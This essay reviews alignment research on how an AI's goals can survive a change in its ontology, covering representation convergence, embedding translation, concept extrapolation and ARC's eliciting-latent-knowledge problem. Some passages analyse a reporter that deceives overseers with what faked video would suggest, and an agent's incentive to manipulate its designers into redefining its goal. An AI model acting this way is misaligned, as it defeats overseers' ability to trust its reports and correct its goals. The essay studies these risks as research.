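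Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

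Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a genuine trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the layers where it is highest tend to set the threshold, though they may not be the layers that match best. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question. Neither side disputes the trend in shared neighbours on the original 1,024 images.

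### Coarse categories and fine distinctions

Those 1,024 images are a small sample of the world. If a collection contains only three pictures of cars, any model that can recognise a car will pick the other two as neighbours of the first. With a million pictures, the models have to choose between thousands of cars. Koepke and colleagues describe a vision model that picks a car in the same pose and a language model that picks a caption about the same make of car, so the two don't match even though both choices are sensible.

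When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored much higher on the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62.

Shi and colleagues point out that part of the fall comes from the size of the collection. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the test becomes far more demanding. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent at every size, the score stayed about the same. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but differ on finer distinctions within them.

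Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the disagreement between vision and language models. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI system write captions of up to 500 words for photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They checked whether vision and language models ranked pairs of photographs in the same order of similarity. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. When measured with CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences between photographs, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent.

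It is also unclear whether better models will close the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, some much newer than those in the original experiment. Among the strongest models, agreement with DINOv2 stopped rising with scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, though it still rose to some extent with scores on tests of common sense and text prediction. The experiment didn't improve the vision models at the same time, so it doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

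Whether coarse agreement is enough depends on the goal. An agent told to keep cars out of a park needs only the category "car", which both kinds of model seem to have. The goal "find more cars like this one" has no definite translation between them, because one model would look for cars in the same pose and the other for cars of the same make. Many goals that matter to people depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between persuasion and manipulation. Both are attempts to change someone's mind, and a model could group them together while agreeing with us about almost every broad category.

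### Agreement about order but not distance

Two models might represent the same things as similar but differ in how similar they represent them to be. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two kinds of agreement separately, using the same 1,024 images and 204 pairs of models as Gröger and colleagues.

You et al. first asked whether models that agree about neighbours also agree about the collection as a whole. For each model, they drew the shortest network of links that connects all the items, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This score also rose with capability, and pairs of models that scored well on it nearly always scored well on neighbours. They took this as evidence of global convergence.

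This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tree score mostly repeats what the neighbour score had already shown. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 per cent of the links that two models' trees share.

You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. With a mild penalty, the neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its value. A penalty ten times stricter left 39 per cent, and one ten times stricter again left 6 per cent. The strictest penalty is very harsh, because a link whose length differs by just 1 per cent loses almost two-thirds of its credit. More tellingly, the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the penalty grew. As models become more capable, they seem to converge much more on which things are related than on the distances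 between them.

Shi and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. They consider two idealised learners that study the same data with different training objectives, both of which reward a learner for placing related items close together. With enough data, if the squared distance between two items is D for the first learner, it is

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

for the second, where t is a setting of the first learner's objective. Both learners rank all distances in the same order, but the second compresses the long ones. If t is 0.5, a squared distance of 2 is twice a squared distance of 1 for the first learner, but only 1.37 times as large for the second. More data won't remove the difference, because each learner has found the best answer to its own objective.

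In a second idealised model, even two runs with the same objective produce different distances, because their random starting values still affect the result however much data they are trained on. Penalising large weights, a common training technique, removes the difference. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in these simple models, but several failed in trained networks that didn't meet the mathematical assumptions.

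Designers who want a goal to survive a change of model should therefore avoid stating it as a distance. Suppose they show an agent some comfortable rooms and tell it to keep the nursery within a distance of 0.2 from the nearest of these samples in its representation. A new model might rank all rooms by similarity to the samples in the same order and still put the nursery at 0.3. A goal of preferring whichever room is more like the samples would survive the change, provided the new model kept that order. The experiments on shared neighbours suggest that real models keep it only roughly.

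### Translating without a dictionary

The studies so far compare models on inputs that the researchers already know how to pair, but an agent looking for a mapping between two ontologies may have no such pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between models without any paired inputs. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to de Blanc's search for a mapping from structure alone.

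Researchers trained a system called vec2vec to convert one language model's text embeddings into another's. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise passages, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. They trained it on a million passages embedded by the first model and a different million embedded by the second, so vec2vec never saw the same passage in both forms.

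The training rewards a translation for four things. Translated embeddings should be hard to tell apart from the second model's own. An embedding should come out unchanged when the system converts it to a shared internal format and back, and when the system translates it to the other model's format and back. Passages should be as similar to each other after translation as they were before. De Blanc also looked for two tables, one for each direction, that preserve the structure of both models. But his models make predictions about actions, whereas an embedding only records which passages resemble each other.

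Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether it was closer to the second model's embedding of the same passage than to any of about 8,000 others. On new passages from the training source, a collection of search questions and answers from Wikipedia, it was closest to the correct embedding between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. For six of the twenty translations between models that they tried, however, the original embedding was closest to the correct one at least 99 per cent of the time without translation, so those pairs of models were already compatible. For the other fourteen, the untranslated embedding was almost never closest to the correct one.

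The results were less reliable on other kinds of text. The table gives the share of exact matches for four of the translations. GTR, GTE, E5, Granite and Stella are embedding models.

| Translation | Wikipedia questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (already compatible) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
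| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The last row is the most worrying for goal translation. On the medical records, an agent told to watch over one particular patient would nearly always have picked the wrong record. The average similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one would not have revealed this problem, because it was 0.82, almost the same as the 0.83 on the Wikipedia text. The translation did keep some information, since the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average out of roughly 8,000, and chance would have put it near the middle.

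Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result, as de Blanc did with his search. An agent in an ontological crisis could do the same only if it could recognise the best result without knowing the right answers.

The vec2vec experiment counts against the claim that structure gives no reason to prefer one mapping to another. There are astronomically many ways to match 8,000 passages with 8,000 others, yet vec2vec found nearly all the right matches on familiar text for most pairs of models. However, the models had all learned from human writing and performed much the same task.

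### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and was not trained on human games. Any concept it shares with human players must therefore come from chess itself rather than from imitation, and it may also have concepts that no human player has.

Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for concepts of that second kind. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They kept patterns that were uncommon in human games and that they could teach to another neural network using example positions. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried to solve new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

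The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Kuhn's historians learn an old scientific vocabulary without translating it. Cappelen and Dever had suggested that people might learn an AI's categories this way, and the grandmasters seem to have done so. But four players are too few to show whether they had grasped a concept or just become used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had also discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network, so the experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Chess players also already share AlphaZero's rules and its aim of winning.

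John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words to talk to AI systems about concepts that one side has and the other lacks. They added invented words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. The invented words resemble Cappelen and Dever's imaginary word "gloobish", except that they conveyed to the model something people already understood. The experiment shows that a new word can change what a model does, but not that people can use new words to learn concepts as foreign to them as AlphaZero's.

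Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a definition that separates these cases in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper about explaining what neural networks do from their internal workings. A person might learn some of the concepts that a machine understands and they don't, through effort, translation or a good explanation. *Alien concepts* are the rest, which the machine uses in its computations but nobody can effectively translate into human terms. By this definition, whatever the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was new to them but not alien.

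Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that systems like today's neural networks have few or no important alien concepts. They say they offer no argument for this, but that interpretability research can't succeed unless something like it is true. The conjecture is hard to test. Researchers who can't explain a concept may just not have found the right explanation yet, and explaining one concept gives them little evidence about the rest. Their tools may also bias which concepts they find. For example, sparse autoencoders, a popular method, rely on the assumption that a network stores each concept as a direction in its representation and uses only a few concepts at a time, so they could miss concepts stored in any other way.

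Concepts that people don't share would make an agent's plans harder for them to check, but concepts in C_H that are missing from C_M matter more for goal translation. An agent could have thousands of concepts we can't understand and still follow our instructions, as long as it also had the concepts we used to write them.

### Human data and unusual cases

Most of these experiments can't distinguish between two explanations of why models agree. The structure of the world may lead them to the same concepts, which is the natural abstraction hypothesis, or they may have learned the concepts from us. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and even a vision model that never sees a caption learns from photographs of things people found worth photographing. Koepke and colleagues remark that we should expect agreement about broad categories given overlapping internet data.

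Whether an AI learned a concept from human writing or from the world may not matter for its first ontology, because a concept of "comfortable" is equally useful either way. It matters once the AI changes its theory, because a new theory is more likely to keep a concept that the world's structure supports than one the AI has only because people talk about it. AlphaZero is better evidence on this point because it never learned from people, but its concepts cover only chess.

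These experiments also use ordinary inputs. A neighbour score compares how two models arrange a particular collection of pictures or passages, and the two could arrange anything outside it quite differently. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, one translation fell from 84 per cent exact matches to 1 per cent on medical records, though the records were in English and described the same world as the training text. A powerful agent's plans could take it much further from anything tested than those records were from the training text.

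None of these experiments tests whether two models agree about which outcomes are good. Two models could give photographs of a wedding and a funeral the same neighbours without either model representing what the guests care about. A concept that researchers can detect in a network may also have no effect on what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under this test, a pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and researchers can make the network misidentify the property by altering the pattern. Shared neighbours are evidence only about the first condition.

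The experiments also compare separate models, whereas an ontological crisis happens to a single agent when its understanding of the world changes. A more direct test would start with a model whose training data left out some discovery, such as the existence of heavy water. Researchers would use human judgements to teach it a goal about water, then train it further on data that included the discovery. They would then check whether the goal still led the model to rank both familiar and new cases as people would after learning the same facts. Repeating the test with a goal about fairness or comfort could show whether concepts of value carry over less well than concepts of physics.

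Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose building communities of AI systems that develop mathematics from different starting concepts and standards, to see which concepts appear in all of them and which depend on where a community began. To describe how a community's mathematics changes, they start from an account by Philip Kitcher that covers its language, accepted statements, forms of reasoning, important questions and standards, any of which can change. Researchers could use such a record to see which of a community's old questions still made sense after its concepts had changed. Hadari and Koberda are concerned with mathematics rather than goals, but a goal that survived many such histories would be a better candidate for an AI than one that had survived only ours.

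## What each answer implies for teaching an AI its goals

Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not about what atoms are made of, build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses this goal because it seems easy to define, since each carbon atom in a diamond is bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the AI's model, atoms are basic objects, carbon is type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers write a utility function that counts the type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 objects on their lists. The AI then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing of type 6, so the utility function finds no diamond anywhere.

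A hand-written goal like this fails whichever position on translation is right. If translation is arbitrary, no repair of the count is better than any other. If partial continuity is enough, there are good reasons to treat a nucleus with six protons as carbon, but the programmers didn't write those reasons into the function.

If the agent avoids translation by keeping its old ontology, its diamond count stays defined but no longer refers to our diamonds. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably take the quantum world for a computer simulation, as the Newtonian agent did, and try to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer. An agent that believed in quarks but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon would make the same choices.

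Arbital calls the missing step *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a formula for it that would yield common-sense behaviour. De Blanc's search is an attempt at something similar for small models. An AI could need rebinding long before it discovers any new physics, because if it merely found a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its memory, the old method of counting them would no longer have anything to count.

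### If translation is arbitrary

If there is no right goal to recover, no procedure can recover it, but designers can still limit how far the AI's ontology changes, keep its plans inside the shared domain, or decide for themselves how to extend the goal to each new kind of case.

Arbital suggests that limiting the change might work if programmers can read updates to the AI's representation quickly enough, or if routine updates leave some levels of description intact. They could then repair the count of diamonds by hand after each update. This looks unrealistic for current systems. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano writes that nobody can use the internal computations of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, to predict how often it will solve a simple kind of mathematics problem. People who can't predict that are unlikely to notice when the model changes how it represents carbon.

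Programmers have less to do if they keep the agent's plans inside the shared domain. The diamond agent could then press graphite into diamond, as factories already do, but could not build a nuclear reactor. It would not need to know which translation was right, because every serious candidate gives pressing graphite almost the same score. But its designers would give up whatever it could do only with its new physics, and those abilities may be why they wanted a capable agent.

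Leaving extensions to people keeps more options open, but people can make such decisions without noticing. Arbital's example is the word "person". Someone who thinks of minds as indivisible can sort the world into persons and everything else. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide whether chimpanzees are persons, since chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but have smaller frontal cortexes than we do and no language with our kind of grammar. Anyone who redefines "person" as a certain arrangement of brain regions and abilities has also decided how much chimpanzees matter, and a programmer might do this thinking it was routine maintenance.

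*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixed goals fail even without a new theory of physics, because AI systems change the world in which words like "fairness" and "helpfulness" have their meaning. It claims that helpfulness is a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation than in a world without it. That seems too strong. A doctor gives different advice during an epidemic, but we don't need a new concept of good advice to explain why. The weaker claim that a written definition of helpfulness may stop fitting the concept is enough to show that somebody has to keep reviewing the definition.

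### Acting under several candidate translations

If continuity is enough, the agent can keep several candidate translations of its goals, act where they agree, and ask for a ruling only where they differ.

The diamond agent's candidates differ over carbon-14. Before chemists knew about nuclei, they recognised carbon by its chemical behaviour and by an atomic weight of about 12. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons and so weighs about 14. It is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The agent could count every nucleus with six protons as carbon, or only the stable forms that make up ordinary diamonds.

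In an invented example, the agent gives a credence of 0.7 to the broad translation, which includes carbon-14, and 0.3 to the narrow one. It can safely grow 10 tonnes of ordinary diamond, or carry out a riskier plan that uses up 80 tonnes of ordinary diamond and produces 180 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond. It could also ask its designers which translation is right, at a loss equivalent to 1 tonne.

| Act | Score if carbon-14 counts | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
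|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bold | 100 | −80 | 46 |
| Ask, then choose | 99 | 9 | 72 |

An agent that maximises its expected score and can't ask will choose the bold act, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 80 = 46. An agent that follows a worst-case rule will choose the safe act, which can't score less than 10. Asking is much better on average than either act, and the first agent should be willing to give up as much as 27 tonnes for the answer. But an agent that strictly follows a worst-case rule would refuse to give up even 1 tonne, because the worst score after asking is 9. Designers who want a cautious agent therefore shouldn't give it that rule without an exception for questions.

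Arbital also recommends that an AI with several matches for "diamond" ask its programmers about the ambiguity instead of optimising a weighted mixture of the matches, especially when they favour different plans.

### What the answer has to report

The expected score of 72 assumes that the designers always answer correctly. If they are right with probability *p*, whichever translation is correct, an agent that follows their answer has an expected score of 90*p* − 18. That is more than 46 only if *p* is above about 71 per cent.

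They also can't be right unless they already had a purpose that bears on the question. If they wanted diamonds that would last, carbon-14 doesn't count, and this was true before anyone asked them. If they wanted as many hard, clear crystals as possible next year, it does count. But if they had no such purpose, their answer will be a new decision, and *p* isn't the probability of anything.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values don't define a single, unchanging target, and that people's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they intend. Its hypothetical example is an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that time, the invention might reasonably have counted as aligned, whatever people concluded later. An agent that asks its designers a question may therefore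 have to specify whether it is asking what they originally meant or what they would say now.

The agent's incentives toward its designers also depend on whether their answer reports a fact or creates the goal. Suppose the agent could talk them into saying that carbon-14 counts. If there is a fact about what they wanted, this would make their answer uninformative, and the agent's expected score would fall from 72 to 45. If their answer creates the goal, the agent could always carry out the bold plan, and its expected score would be 99. So an agent that treats its designers' decisions as the source of its goal has an incentive to manipulate them. One safeguard, which Arbital lists among its open research problems, is for the agent to treat the boundaries of its goal's categories as historical facts that its future actions can't change. This is hard to combine with the pessimist's advice to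 let humans decide how to extend the goal, because they would make those decisions in the future.

The calculation also needs both translations to use the same scale. Multiplying all of a utility function's scores by 10, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change how it ranks acts. But if we multiply the scores in the narrow translation by 10, the bold act's expected score falls to −170 and the safe act's rises to 37. If we instead add 100 to them, the worst-case rule switches to the bold act, whose worst score is now 20.

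In this example, the shared domain fixes the scale. Both translations assign 0 to doing nothing and 1 to a tonne of ordinary diamond, so stretching or shifting one of them would make them disagree about familiar cases. Rival translations of a single goal therefore have an advantage over rival moral theories, which may have no common starting point. The advantage disappears if the designers only ranked outcomes. If they told an agent that a holiday is better than a day's work, and a day's work is better than a toothache, they did not say how much better. One translation in terms of pleasure and another in terms of fulfilled wishes could both keep that ranking and still have no common unit.

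### Concept extrapolation

An agent can hold several candidates only if it can generate them. Stuart Armstrong calls this part of *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending a concept from the conditions in which an AI learned it to new ones. He discusses it in *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He says that some old concepts have a single real successor, while others have more than one. For example, "hot" led to both the physicist's definition of temperature and the scientific study of how warm things feel. He describes a continuum that runs from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to handling a change of ontology.

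Armstrong's method gets its candidates from unlabelled data. Suppose an AI learns to label pictures that show one handwritten digit above another, and in every training picture the two digits are the same. It could base its labels on the top digit, the bottom digit, or any of hundreds of smaller features, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If it then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, so it needs one candidate for each. If it sees pictures in which the left and right halves of digits differ, it needs other candidates. The new data don't show which candidate is right, but they reduce hundreds of possibilities to a few that matter.

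*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the method, called ACE, on a simple video game. An agent learned to play on levels where the only reward was a coin at the far right. Such agents usually learn to run right rather than to fetch the coin, so they run past it when researchers move it. ACE used unrewarded play on 50 levels with the coin in random places to produce two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". One version of the agent then pursued the average of the two. The other pursued the correct goal, which a person chose after looking at a picture of success under each candidate.

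| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The second version improved on standard training by about twice as much as the first did, and it needed only one answer from a person. It still missed the coin on more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent would do if it had the true reward throughout, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from misunderstanding the goal and how much from playing badly. The algorithm is proprietary, and this was its only test environment.

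Varying the coin's position in training is a simpler cure for this particular failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But designers can do this only because they know that coins can move. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have included carbon-14 in their examples. Concept extrapolation is more promising for cases like that, although CoinRun doesn't test this, because the agent's world still consists of coins, walls and monsters after the change.

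Averaging worked in CoinRun partly because an agent can satisfy both goals by fetching the coin and then running to the end. When goals compete for resources, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of their scores, which would lead the agent to compromise instead of sacrificing one goal to the other. If an agent has 100 units to divide between two goals and each goal's score equals its share, the total is highest when each gets 50, and giving either goal nothing makes the total negative infinity.

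Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. His wish for a large bank balance could mean that he always wants it to be large, or that he wants it to be large only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and small after that. After that point, no compromise between the two is possible. Armstrong accepted that his method fails for directly opposed goals and called it a placeholder, but he would ignore the second candidate unless something in Filan's behaviour supported it. This is the right reply, because there is no reason to think Filan meant a goal that reverses arbitrarily. But it shows that the safety of a compromise depends on which candidates the agent includes.

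Armstrong doesn't think human values have a true essence that a good enough method would be bound to find. He concludes that nobody can say in advance that extrapolation must succeed or must fail. He cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success. Most of the men who signed that sentence would have rejected votes for women, so this extrapolation overturned a judgement they thought was clear. It also took well over a century of argument among people who could refuse to go along with it.

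### Keeping the old model usable

Designers who hope to do without translation must instead keep the description in which they stated the goal available as the agent learns, and keep its connection to the agent's newer models accurate.

People manage this by thinking at several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane, about atoms when choosing an alloy, and about nuclei when shielding a reactor. Arbital proposes giving AIs *multi-level maps* of this kind. A goal about diamonds could then stay at the level of atoms even if the agent's theory of what atoms are made of changed. According to Arbital, there is no known formal account of how to reason about probabilities with such maps, even with unlimited computing power.

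Another of its proposals is to restrict the agent to theories written in a language people can search. A program could then search each new theory for whatever fits a description of carbon, so nobody would need to know in advance how the agent represents carbon. Arbital's sample description is a thing made of six smaller things of each of three kinds, bonded to four similar things.

Even this description involves a choice about translation. Taken literally, it fits only carbon with six neutrons, but about 1 per cent of natural carbon has seven. Since an atom fits the description only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, about 5 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would fail. The designers could easily spot and correct this mistake, because they know what a diamond is. They would have more trouble with carbon-14, for the reasons that made it a hard case earlier.

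If the search finds several matches, the agent can ask its programmers which one they meant, but it must first find the programmers in its new ontology. Arbital describes an agent whose goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but which can find only quantum fields. A critic commenting on the page argued that this problem comes from writing definitions by hand, and that whatever procedure first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new theory. The critic is right about systems that learn words from experience, as language models do. But after relearning the concept, the agent must still pick out the same people, or it may put its questions to someone else.

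### Answers that people would have believed anyway

Asking also depends on the designers understanding the question. If the agent describes its bold plan as "180 tonnes of diamond for 80", they will probably approve it without learning anything about carbon-14. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that people and AIs have to align their descriptions of a situation before it makes sense to align their values.

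In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published a report on this difficulty under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC describes the core problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. In the standard example, an AI operates a vault that contains a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is going on. People train the reporter on cases they can check themselves.

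Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the state of the diamond in the AI's model and reports it. The *human simulator* predicts what the cameras will show and reports what a person watching the footage would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
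| Nobody breaks in | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | A diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters' answers differ only in the last row, where people can't give the right answer. If a faked video gets into the training data by accident, people will label it "yes", and training will favour the simulator. The simulator's mapping is the one a bilingual agent would use if it predicted its sensor readings with the new theory and explained them with the old one.

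Christiano worried that the human simulator may also be easier to learn than the translator, because it only has to capture how people interpret what they see. The translator has to capture the correspondence between two ontologies, which may be much more complicated. If the AI represents the vault as billions of particles, for example, the translator has to find the ones that make up the diamond.

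Penalising complicated or slow reporters may therefore fail, because it may eliminate the translator before the simulator. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: a simulator could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without indicating whether the diamond was there.

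In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said that for each training strategy it had thought of so far, it could describe a case that would defeat it, and offered up to $50,000 for a better idea. ARC said these worst cases might not come up in practice. It suspected that better training data would not be enough, and that a solution would have to use the structure of the AI's model as well as the AI's answers.

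Christiano was more optimistic about things in the AI's ontology for which people have no concept. He tentatively thought that events we can't understand cause trouble only if they have consequences we can understand. For example, designers who have never heard of neutrons can still understand that one kind of diamond will slowly turn into gas. If he is right, the agent can ask its designers a question without first explaining its new physics, but it has to predict the consequences in their terms and report them honestly, even when the cameras would show something more pleasing.

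### Whether an AI could extend our concepts without us

ARC limited its problem to questions with clear answers that the AI knows. A February 2022 response to its report argued that a solution might still extend far beyond those questions, and that this should make us suspicious.

The response defines an *automated ontology identifier* as a method that takes an AI's predictive model and people's answers to a set of easy cases, and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We can trust that new answer, so we can add the case to the easy set and apply the method again. If this always works, it stops only when it has covered every case. A few ordinary answers about diamonds in vaults would then be enough to produce a machine that could determine what counts as a diamond in any situation.

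The argument works only if, at every round, we can find a predictive model that computes something relevant to the remaining cases. The response assumes that we always can, and it doesn't prove that the process would ever finish. A method that settled one case per round could run forever and leave most cases unanswered.

It is unclear where all this information would come from. In an example from the discussion, a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks perfect, but the dog starves because its body can no longer digest any food on Earth. Nobody would mind the same change in a diamond. To know that the change matters for "healthy" but not for "diamond", a system apparently has to know what we value about dogs and diamonds, and no answer in its training data covered that.

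One reader replied that a translation doesn't have to cover every case. The reporter could answer the clear ones and say "ambiguous" about the rest, and an agent seeking a definite "yes" would look for plans that avoid ambiguity. We can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. Another reader noticed that the argument first excludes ambiguous cases but later requires the method to answer them. The response had anticipated something like this, arguing that a system can't know when to stop extending a concept unless it already understands our values, since we revise our concepts precisely when they stop serving our purposes.

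The reply is strong enough to save the idea of a translation with gaps. A system needs much less knowledge to notice a possible gap than to fill it. Among the dogs people have known, those with sound organs could also digest food. An AI that predicts what will happen to the mirror-image dog can see that it will have sound organs but be unable to digest food, and can ask about this without knowing which of the two we care about. But features that used to occur together often stop doing so, and an AI that knew nothing of our values would also have to ask whether a dog is still healthy after moving to a new house. The AI therefore needs some knowledge of our values to keep the number of questions manageable. Unnecessary questions waste the designers' time, but the dog could die if the AI misses a gap.

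### Where this work stands in 2026

Nobody has published a general solution to ARC's problem. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a third-party summary, reports that ARC has moved away from the approaches in its 2021 report. ARC now plans to find mechanistic explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new conditions, and train against the predicted failures.

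In the vault example, such an explanation should show whether the reporter's answers are right because they depend on the diamond or because they depend on the picture. It would distinguish the two reporters before any thief had faked a video. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

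Other researchers are trying to use what language models already know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under a range of evaluators, from poorly to well informed, and tells it which kind it faces. In deployment, the researchers ask it to answer as it would to an ideal evaluator. The idea is plausible given the evidence they cite that models often represent the truth internally before they reliably express it.

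However, ARC's old counterexample still applies. A model could learn to predict what increasingly well-informed people would believe, and its answers would match the truth up to the level of the best evaluator in its training. Beyond that level, it might report the truth or continue to report what a slightly better informed person would be fooled into believing, because the training examples would fit both behaviors.

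Even if a reporter's answers were always true, they would not settle whether the diamond agent should count carbon-14. The designers would learn that half of a carbon-14 diamond decays in 5,700 years, and they would still have to work out whether that matters to them.
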